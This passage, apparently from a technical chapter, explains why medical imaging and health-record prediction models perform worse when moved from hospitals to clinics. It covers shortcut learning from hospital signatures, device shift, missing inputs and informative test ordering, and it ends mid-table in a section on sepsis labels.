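Early diabetic retinopathy, or retinal damage from diabetes, shows up as microaneurysms, which are bulges in the smallest blood vessels. Most are under 0.1 mm wide. A photograph with a 40-degree field covers about 12 mm of retina. If software shrinks it to 224 pixels across, a common input size for image networks, each pixel covers about 0.05 mm, so a microaneurysm fills one or two pixels. Suppose it fills one and is 45 brightness levels darker than its surroundings. If an unsteady hand blurs the photograph and spreads that darkness evenly over nine pixels, each is only 5 levels darker, and camera noise can hide the difference. No model can fully repair this, because any model gives the same score to a sick and a healthy patient if their images have the same pixels.

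Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, measured how much performance fell in the field. The Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed the system on photographs taken through dilated pupils, and Zeiss sells it as VISUHEALTH-AI DR. Field workers going house to house in 20 regions of India used a handheld Zeiss camera to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes through undilated pupils. The product's intended use includes that camera and undilated pupils.

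The test covered 20,489 eyes of 11,199 people. The system found 63% of the eyes with referable retinopathy (moderate or worse), a measure called sensitivity, and 30% of the eyes it flagged had the condition. Three earlier systems had sensitivities of 90% to 93% when tested on photographs from hospital-style screening.

The system can also reject an image as ungradable, or too poor to judge. It rejected 65% of the eyes that human graders considered ungradable and gave a diagnosis for the other 35%. It also rejected 9% of the eyes that the graders could judge. Since ungradable eyes need a hospital examination too, a screening programme mainly needs the system to refer the right people to hospital. It referred 72% of the eyes that the graders would have referred, and 14% of the rest. At some sites more than 30% of eyes were ungradable. Nurses in Thai clinics also had this problem when a retinopathy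 system rejected their photographs.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test's design. Graders had every photograph of an eye, while the system received only those centred on the macula, the area of sharpest vision, so Nunez do Rio and colleagues call their result a worst case. The photographs were also hard for people to grade. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement on referable disease was 0.60 between the first two graders and 0.47 between the system and the final grade.

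Other studies they cite suggest that neither the small pupil nor the handheld camera fully explains the result. One system reached sensitivities of 89% and 92% on undilated photographs taken inside two clinics. Another reached 96% for any retinopathy on smartphone photographs, but hospital-trained staff took those through dilated pupils. The algorithms differed, so the comparison is rough. In the Indian study, though, all 20 sites used the same camera, and results still varied widely. The F-score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 66% for referable disease at the best site and 40% overall. The operators, the patients' eyes and the conditions in their homes must account for much of that variation.

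In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of device and location on a model that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. They developed the model on images of 9,462 women, taken with digital SLR cameras and with a cerviscope, a specialised camera for the cervix. On held-out images from those devices, the AUROC was 0.88 for separating normal from the rest and 0.82 for separating precancer or cancer from the rest. On 1,669 photographs that health workers in six countries took with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone, it fell to 0.65 and 0.60. The model classified none of the phone images as normal, although 598 were. It also gave similar scores to repeated photographs of the same woman, so a second picture would not have exposed the error.

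Ahmed and colleagues then trained a version that included phone images from five of the countries and tested it on the sixth, Bolivia. The AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.79. They concluded that changing the device harms performance more than changing the country, and that a model needs no retraining for a new country if it has already been trained on images from that device. The AUROC of 0.79 supports these conclusions better than the 0.70, which is only 0.05 above the result without any phone images.

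When they added phone images of up to 350 women to the training data, the AUROC on phone images of other women from the same six countries rose to about 0.9. But the diagnoses differed greatly between countries. Brazil supplied 410 of the 606 images of precancer or cancer and no other images, while 231 of Cameroon's 266 images were normal. A model that recognised the country could therefore guess many of the diagnoses. The countries did not form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the model's features, which is evidence that the model did not do this, but such a plot may miss a cue that a network can use.

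### When the image identifies the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this kind of guessing on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 images from three US sources: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of care providers in Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, Mount Sinai images, or both, and measured how well each version detected pneumonia in patients outside its training set.

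| Trained on | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models performed significantly worse on external data than on internal data in three of five comparisons. The two exceptions were the Indiana tests of models trained at a single hospital. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so these tests could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

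The figure of 0.931 needs an explanation, because the same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The explanation is prevalence. Reports described pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other images. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image high and every NIH image low, without regard to the lungs, has an AUROC of

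$$\frac{1+0.92-0.20}{2}=0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and measured 0.861.

A network can apply this rule only if it can identify an image's source. A second network, trained to do this, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, because the tokens differed between hospitals. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cause could be differences in acquisition, processing or compression that affect the whole image.

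The network could even distinguish departments within one hospital. In a Mount Sinai test, it correctly assigned all 6,254 portable X-rays to the wards or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the make of machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

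To test whether such differences cause the shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below applies the formula above to each cohort.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC from the hospital alone | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
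|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on its internal test. In Indiana it did no better, and probably worse. The confidence intervals for Indiana overlap (0.55 to 0.73 for the last row, 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced cohort), so the evidence that the internal test was inflated is stronger than the evidence that the model did worse in Indiana. Pooling hospitals isn't in itself a mistake. On the original data, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, though the intervals were again wide.

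The sources differed in labeling and patients as well as equipment. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

When a developer combines images of sick patients from a tertiary hospital with images of healthy people from a check-up centre, the camera becomes as closely linked to disease as in the most extreme cohorts. A model can then learn to predict disease from the camera's effects on the image. This shortcut cannot separate sick patients from healthy ones at a primary clinic, where every patient is imaged with the same camera.

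Treatment can leave a similar mark. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain that is plainly visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. A patient who arrives at a clinic with an untreated pneumothorax has no drain. Zech and colleagues point out that a model using a shortcut based on common medical practice may even pass an external test, because other hospitals use chest drains too.

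### Equal scores, different cues

Suppose a hospital's images contain a genuine sign of disease in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a marker token in the same proportions. Model A relies on the sign and model B on the token. Both have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% at the hospital. At a clinic that never uses the token, model A still has 90% for both, while model B passes everyone and finds no disease at all. In the notation used earlier,

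$$R_P(f_A)=R_P(f_B)\quad\text{but}\quad R_Q(f_A)\neq R_Q(f_B)$$

A larger held-out test does not help to choose between the two models, because it only narrows the Hoeffding margin around two identical scores. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally good models training produces. The outcome then depends on details that nobody chose for medical reasons, such as the network's design, its random starting weights or the order of the training images.

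Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on NIH images, a DenseNet, which is the type that Zech and colleagues used, and a vision transformer. Averaged over 14 findings, the DenseNet's AUROC at NIH was 0.847 and the transformer's was 0.837. With thresholds set on NIH images, the transformer flagged 2% more findings than the DenseNet at NIH, but 41% more at Stanford and 29% more in Hanoi. Their AUROCs stayed within about two points of each other at Stanford and in Hanoi, so the networks differed mainly in how many patients each would have flagged.

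Those networks differ in design as well as in their cues. Random variation alone had a modest effect in a study of tissue slides. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained one large model three times with different random seeds, and its F-score on unfamiliar scanners ranged from 0.801 to 0.821. Choosing a better type of network is unlikely to solve the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust and the datasets mattered more than the design.

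### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a huge collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. The model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a small classifier turns the embedding into a diagnosis. If the embedding contains information that identifies the hospital of origin, every classifier built on it can use the hospital as a shortcut.

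de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from tissue slides, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch i they found the k = 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They then counted how many of these neighbours shared its cancer type y and how many shared its centre c:

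$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

This ratio is the robustness index. A value below 1 means that embeddings are grouped by centre more than by cancer type. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the exception, Virchow2, scored 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon, which scored 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

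These signatures caused errors. De Jong and colleagues looked at patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type, and at the neighbours responsible. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, evaluated 20 models and still found robustness deficits in all of them. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the researchers could use any model's embeddings to identify which centre most patches came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the models' scores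 from an earlier version of the study, ranging from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index with a maximum of 1. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and then statistically removing differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance.

Developers now compete on this measure. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its three models are the most robust of those it compared. There seems to be no survey of hospital signatures on this scale for radiology foundation models. An ordinary network easily identified the hospital in 2018, so these larger models probably can too.

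### Training for unfamiliar scanners

Developers can try to remove the signature before it reaches the model. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) does this for mammograms by histogram matching, which adjusts an image's brightness values until their distribution matches that of a reference image. Only the breast is adjusted, because including the black background would distort the match. On two outside datasets, the method reduced the difference between sites and beat several more elaborate techniques at classifying breast density.

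*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) instead corrects the embeddings. The method uses slides scanned on several machines to learn how each scanner shifts the embeddings, then estimates the shift for a region of interest from other regions of the same slide. This reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners by 16% to 39%, so most of the distance remained.

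Another approach is to train the network to favour patterns that hold across several scanners. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a paper in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six such methods. For grading prostate cancer on MRI, the best method raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar data from 0.613 to 0.678. This is a real gain, but the model still ranks almost a third of patient pairs in the wrong order, so it is of little use to a clinic.

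Gao and colleagues broke down the loss in performance on an unfamiliar scanner. Their models distinguished dividing cells, a sign of how aggressive a tumour is, from look-alikes in 150 breast cancer cases, 50 from each of three scanners. They trained the models on two scanners and tested them on the third, where the best foundation model had an F-score of 0.814. Foundation models are slow, so developers often train a small network to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. After distillation, the small network scored 0.725, only slightly better than the 0.711 it reached when trained on experts' labels alone. Distillation did improve its AUROC, meaning that it ranked the cells better, but the threshold chosen on the old scanners was wrong for the new one.

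Gao and colleagues corrected much of this by adding the same constant to all the small network's scores. They chose the constant so that the network's predictions agreed with the large model's on unlabelled images from the new scanner, and five images were nearly enough to set it. The F-score rose to 0.762, as high as when the threshold was chosen using labelled images from that scanner. Updating the averages that the network uses to standardise its internal signals raised the score to 0.777. Retraining on unlabelled images from the new scanner raised it to 0.788, which still left about a quarter of the gap to the large model.

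They also found that the prevalence correction described earlier can make predictions worse when the scanner changes. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the small network flagged only 21% because the scanner had lowered the network's scores. Standard methods for estimating prevalence from unlabelled data put the share of dividing cells at only 4% to 9%, and adjusting the predictions to match reduced the F-score to between 0.52 and 0.55. These methods assume that P(X|Y) is unchanged, but a new scanner changes it. A clinic whose model flags few patients therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether its patients are healthier or its camera has lowered the scores.

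Chest X-ray models show the same pattern of good ranking and bad thresholds. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their DenseNet from NIH to Stanford, its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%, although its AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82. An external validation that reported only the AUROC would have missed the drop in sensitivity.

### Whether heatmaps reveal the errors

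Many imaging products show a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the prediction. It is meant to help doctors spot untrustworthy predictions, such as a pneumonia diagnosis where the map highlights a metal token. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps expose individual errors at a new hospital, using 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi and 303,768 decisions by each network.

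The maps often highlighted the wrong place. On a set of Stanford findings that radiologists had outlined, the hottest point of the DenseNet's map fell inside the outline 58% of the time. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline 89% of the time.

An imprecise heatmap could still help detect errors, so the researchers measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest and checked whether correct flags scored higher than false ones. For the DenseNet, this measure's AUROC was 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, where 0.5 is chance. The network's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold, did better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector set up at NIH never raised the detector's AUROC by more than about 0.01.

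In Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the rule learned at NIH adjusted for concentration in the wrong direction. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

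## Data dimensions: what happens when the clinic does not record the model's inputs

A clinic can have the same kind of patients as a hospital, and equally good equipment, and still lack some of the information a model needs. A trained model is a function of a fixed list of inputs:

$$\hat p=f(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_d)$$

A model trained on 38 inputs needs 38 values for every patient, so the software has to fill in any value the clinic did not record. A blood test that nobody did provides no data, unlike a poor photograph, which the model can still process.

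Even when a clinic records an input, it may record too little of it. It may measure blood pressure once when the model expects a day of hourly readings. If the software then sets the change since the last reading to zero, it records the patient as stable when nobody knows the trend. Short histories cause a similar error. A model that searches a record for an earlier stroke will miss one that another hospital treated. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that one site's data can miss critical events because patients receive care at several institutions.

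### What a missing input costs

Suppose a hospital model predicts whether a patient with an infection will deteriorate. Its only input is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and it calculates the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-3+0.8\times\text{lactate}$$

For a patient with a lactate of 5 millimoles per litre, the log-odds are 1 and the risk is 73%. If a clinic without the test fills in a normal value of 1, the log-odds fall to −2.2 and the same patient's risk appears to be about 10%.

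Mismatched units can do as much damage as missing values. Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre, which gives numbers about nine times larger than millimoles per litre. A healthy person's result of 1 becomes 9, and the model puts their risk at 98.5%. Staff would probably notice that error quickly, because every patient would appear to be in danger, but a false risk of 10% is much harder to notice.

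Better software cannot recover the missing information. Write X<sub>S</sub> for the inputs that the clinic does record. The best possible prediction is the patient's risk averaged over all the values the missing inputs could have:

$$P(Y=1\mid x_S)=E\left[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

One measure of the cost is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not). Losing the other inputs raises the lowest achievable Brier score by

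$$E\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(P(Y=1\mid X)\mid X_S\right)\right]$$

If the missing inputs would have changed any patient's estimated risk, given what the clinic already knows, no algorithm can recover all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy does not fall if a missing test only duplicates one the clinic records.

Suppose the formula holds at the clinic, where 95% of patients have a lactate of 1 and 5% have a lactate of 5. Without the lactate test, the best prediction for every patient is 13%, and the lowest achievable Brier score rises from 0.095 to 0.114. That prediction is right on average, but it doesn't help staff find the 5% of patients whose risk is 73%.

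### Ways to fill the gap

Developers have several ways to handle a missing input. To compare them, suppose that 60% of the hospital patients who had the test had a lactate of 1 and 40% had a lactate of 5. Suppose also that 2% of the hospital patients who did not have the test deteriorated. Each method then gives all the clinic's patients the same risk, which should be 13%:

| Method | Predicted risk |
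|---|---|
| Fill in a normal value (1) | 10% |
| Fill in the average of the hospital's tested patients (2.6) | 28% |
| Add an input that records whether the test is missing | 2% |
| Train a smaller model, without lactate, on the hospital's tested patients | 35% |

Filling in a normal value comes closest here, but only because most of the clinic's patients have normal values. The error would be larger in a clinic with sicker patients.

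Replacing a missing value with the hospital average makes the prediction reflect the hospital's case mix. Even the clinic's own average lactate, 1.2, would give a risk of 11.5% instead of 13%, because risk does not rise in a straight line with lactate. More careful imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other inputs, or draws several plausible values and averages the resulting predictions. This can bring the prediction closer to P(Y|X<sub>S</sub>) but cannot improve on it, because the imputed values add no information to X<sub>S</sub>. The imputation rule is also learned from patients who had the test, who may differ from those who did not.

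An internal test may not reveal how much a model depends on imputation. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that predicts complications from series of blood tests. Removing the imputation step changed its median AUROC by less than 0.005 on the internal test set, where the full model scored 0.740. The change was larger in two outside groups of patients.

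A smaller model avoids the empty places altogether, but it has a less obvious weakness. Write M for the missing inputs. The relation that the smaller model learns is

$$P(Y\mid x_S)=\sum_{m}P(Y\mid x_S,m)\,P(m\mid x_S)$$

The last factor depends on the site. In the example, the relation between lactate and risk is the same in both places, so a model that includes lactate faces only covariate shift. Without lactate, the average risk is 35% among the hospital's tested patients and 13% at the clinic. Removing lactate therefore turns covariate shift into concept shift, and correcting the smaller model requires outcomes from the clinic.

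*When Validation Fails* (2025) tried this remedy. The researchers built a model to predict blood pressure from one collection of hospital records, MIMIC-III, and tested it on another, eICU. On the internal test, its R² for systolic pressure (the share of the variation it explained) was 0.248. To rule out imputation as the cause of poor external results, they also tried a version with only the 16 inputs available in both collections. That version's external R² was −0.115, worse than predicting the average for everyone. Missing inputs were therefore not the main problem, or at least not the only one. Both collections come from intensive care, so the result is weak evidence of how a small model would do in a clinic.

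### What the decision to test reveals

The 2% in the table comes from a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 when a test is absent and 0 when it is present. The indicator is useful at the hospital because doctors order lactate for patients who worry them, so 35% of tested patients deteriorate but only 2% of untested ones do. The order alone is therefore a strong sign of risk, even before the laboratory produces a result.

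At a clinic that cannot measure lactate, the missing-value indicator is 1 for every patient. Patients whom a hospital doctor would have tested immediately get the same 2% estimate as those who look well. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) points out that a test can be absent because a clinician judged it unnecessary. Researchers call measurement informative when the presence or timing of a test carries information about the patient. At the clinic, the missing lactate result reflects only the lack of a laboratory.

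Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong this information can be. They used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals saw in one year, excluding those over 89 or of unknown age or sex. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they examined whether merely having had the test was associated with survival about three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race, it was for 233 of the tests. Patients who had the test had a higher chance of death for 211 of these and a lower chance for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

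Agniel and colleagues then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. One or the other improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals collect routine samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds, while tests at unusual hours often reflect concern about a patient. Whether the patient was in hospital or an outpatient explained only part of the pattern that Agniel and colleagues found.

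These models were deliberately simple, each using a single type of test, so the comparison does not show that timing would matter as much in a model with hundreds of inputs. Lactate was one of the exceptions, because its value predicted survival better than its timing did, although the two together did better still. Agniel and colleagues caution that a survival model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. A clinic open from eight to five has no 4 a.m. tests, and if a courier collects its samples twice a week, the day of the test depends mostly on the courier's schedule.

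Leaving out the indicator doesn't necessarily hide which tests were done. If the software always fills in exactly 1.00 for a missing result, a network can learn that this value usually means "not tested". The journal version of the cancer study, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, acknowledges that even after imputation, its model can still partly access information about which tests were done.

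Sicker patients also tend to have longer records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics with the anaesthetists' ratings of their health. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Developers who keep only patients with plenty of data therefore select an unusually sick group. A model trained on that group may then wrongly predict that a clinic's patients are healthy because their records are thin.

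### Appendicitis models in Regensburg and Düsseldorf

Two German studies show what happens to a model when doctors record different things. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Diagnosis, Management and Severity* (Marcinkevics, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2021) used data from 430 patients at a specialised children's hospital in Regensburg to develop models for children with suspected appendicitis. The inputs covered symptoms, examination findings, blood and urine tests, and ultrasound. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on 301 children at a general hospital in Düsseldorf.

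The largest differences were in the ultrasound findings. Among children for whom doctors recorded whether they could see the appendix, it was visible in 64.5% in Regensburg and 24.3% in Düsseldorf. The Düsseldorf data contained no information on blood flow in the appendix. The two hospitals performed and documented ultrasound differently. Their staffing also differed: Regensburg's patients saw paediatric surgeons or residents in paediatrics and paediatric surgery, while residents in general or orthopaedic surgery admitted some of Düsseldorf's.

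Whether the appendix was visible, and its diameter, were among the three inputs that mattered most for the diagnosis. A doctor who cannot see the appendix cannot measure it. The researchers filled such gaps by nearest-neighbour imputation, which finds the five patients most similar on the recorded inputs and uses their values. This table gives the AUROC of the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and was the best of the three types in Düsseldorf:

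| Prediction | Regensburg | Düsseldorf | Düsseldorf, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis or not | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Surgery or not | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Complicated appendicitis or not | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

To retrain the model, the researchers added 80% of the Düsseldorf patients to the training data and tested on the rest. The test set had only about 60 children, so the small changes in the last column could be due to chance. The scores still stayed well below those from Regensburg. That would be expected if the missing ultrasound findings were part of the problem, because retraining cannot supply measurements that were never taken.

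Missing inputs do not explain the whole drop. The Düsseldorf children were younger than those in Regensburg, more of them had appendicitis (76% compared with 57%), and some fell ill during the COVID-19 pandemic. Local doctors tended to refer children to the Düsseldorf surgeons once the diagnosis was fairly clear, so this general hospital had the more obvious cases. For children who did not have surgery, the researchers also used the diameter of the appendix to decide retrospectively who had appendicitis, so the diameter's importance as an input is partly built into the labels.

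Both hospitals had ultrasound machines and surgeons. A village clinic with neither would lack every ultrasound input.

### Health-record foundation models

Developers hoped that foundation models would reduce the need to build a separate model for each hospital. A health-record foundation model reads a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It converts each event into a token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most of these models learn by predicting the next token. As with image models, a small classifier then turns the network's summary of the patient's history into a prediction.

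The first obstacle is that hospitals use different coding systems. *MedRep* (2025) gives the example of one hospital that stores diagnoses in SNOMED CT and another that uses ICD-10. Even hospitals that convert their records to a common standard, OMOP, sometimes give the same concept different identifiers. The model then processes those identifiers as unrelated events, or drops the ones that were not in its training data.

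In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a model from a children's hospital in Toronto on adult patients in Boston. Its vocabulary did not include 69.8% of the Boston events. Its average AUROC over 13 tasks was still 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained from scratch in Boston. The loss is surprisingly small, partly because the researchers trained the final classifiers on Boston patients. A clinic that installed a finished product would not have that advantage.

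The same experiment is also relevant to informative measurement. Training the model on separate events for a test's order, sample collection and result improved its predictions in Toronto but neither helped nor harmed them in Boston. The Boston data did not contain these separate steps, so the experiment could not show whether a different pattern of ordering would have misled the model.

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, found much larger losses. They trained a model on Boston records from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on pandemic-era patients at the University of Chicago, using only the first 24 hours of each admission. The first two columns below give the AUROC with final classifiers trained only on Boston data. For the third, they also fine-tuned the whole network for each task on Boston data, and for the fourth, they continued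 fine-tuning on a small sample from Chicago.

| Outcome | Boston | Chicago | Chicago, network adjusted in Boston | Chicago, network also adjusted locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later admission to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

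Without adjustment, the model was barely better than chance at predicting intensive care in Chicago. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death is a distinct, well-documented event, whereas intensive care and ventilation depend on local policy and available beds. Adjusting the model with about 7,000 local admissions for training and 4,600 for choosing settings recovered most of the lost performance for intensive care and ventilation, but made predictions of death and long stays slightly worse. The local sample came from the first weeks of the pandemic, which may not have been representative of the following two years.

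Record length also differed, with first-day records averaging 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago. In Boston, the admissions that an outlier detector flagged as unusual averaged 467 tokens and 10.7% ended in death, compared with 62 tokens and 1.4% for the rest. In Chicago, even unflagged admissions averaged 352 tokens, yet only 1.5% ended in death. A long record was therefore a sign of severe illness in Boston but ordinary in Chicago. The study did not test how much this difference contributed to the errors. The outlier detector would not have been a reliable warning, because the AUROC for intensive care was only 0.556 even among the Chicago admissions it did not flag.

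A third transfer used only ordinary hospital records. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested a Stanford-trained model at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, with final classifiers trained locally. The transferred model did worse than the same type of model trained at Columbia, and worse than conventional models built for each task. Columbia's patients had events on an average of 118.4 days a year, compared with 28.6 in the Stanford data. The researchers note that they tested only one transferred model at one centre.

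### Reading descriptions instead of codes

One response is to stop relying on codes. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) built a model that instead reads a short description of each event, such as the name of a blood test, so it can process names it has never encountered. The model converts each number to its position relative to the laboratory's reference range, where 0 is the lower limit and 1 the upper. With a normal range of 0.5 to 2 millimoles per litre, a lactate of 5 becomes (5 − 0.5)/1.5 = 3. In milligrams per decilitre, the same lactate is 45 and the range is 4.5 to 18, which gives (45 − 4.5)/13.5 = 3, so the unit doesn't change the model's input.

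When the researchers renamed the events in the Toronto records, PORTER kept 97.1% of the average AUROC of a model trained on the new names. That figure slightly overstates PORTER's performance, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the model trained on the new names scored 0.85, PORTER would have lost about 7% of the margin above chance. On the Boston data, PORTER did better than a fixed-vocabulary model on 31 of 36 tasks.

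Reading descriptions helps when two sites record the same event under different names. It cannot help when the clinic never recorded the event.

### Starting from what clinics record

The alternative is to begin with inputs that are available outside hospitals. *CardioMeta* (2026) comes close to this with a model that predicts diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease. One version uses only inputs found in both a US population survey and a Boston hospital's records. Despite the shared inputs, performance fell sharply when the model trained on the survey was applied directly to the hospital's patients, and training on some of those patients recovered only part of the loss. The hospital's patients were older and sicker, and their diagnoses came from medical records instead of standardised measurements.

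Some developers have also trained models on primary care data. BEHRT, one of the health-record models listed by Jeanselme and colleagues, was trained on the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of British general-practice records. But many village clinics lack the long, coded histories that British practices keep. No one seems to have published a test of a health-record foundation model designed for the few inputs that such clinics reliably have.

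## Workflow: how staff, labels and treatment change what a prediction means

The label a model learns to predict results from a chain of decisions. Someone decides to examine the patient, a test or an opinion settles the diagnosis, a doctor or clerk enters a code, and treatment may begin at any stage. If a clinic does any of this differently, concept shift can occur even when its patients, equipment and recorded inputs match the hospital's.

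### How practice enters the label

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, shows the problem clearly because no single test confirms it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used the common Sepsis-3 criteria, which count patients as cases only if they show signs of organ damage and their doctors have ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and given antibiotics.

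In simplified form, let D = 1 if a patient has sepsis and T = 1 if doctors recognise and treat it. The label Y is 1 only if both are, so

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=P(D=1\mid x)\,P(T=1\mid D=1,x)$$

The first factor depends on the patients and the second on their doctors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with an infection, and its doctors recognise sepsis easily in patients with a fever but usually miss it in the others:

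| | With fever | Without fever |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 700 |
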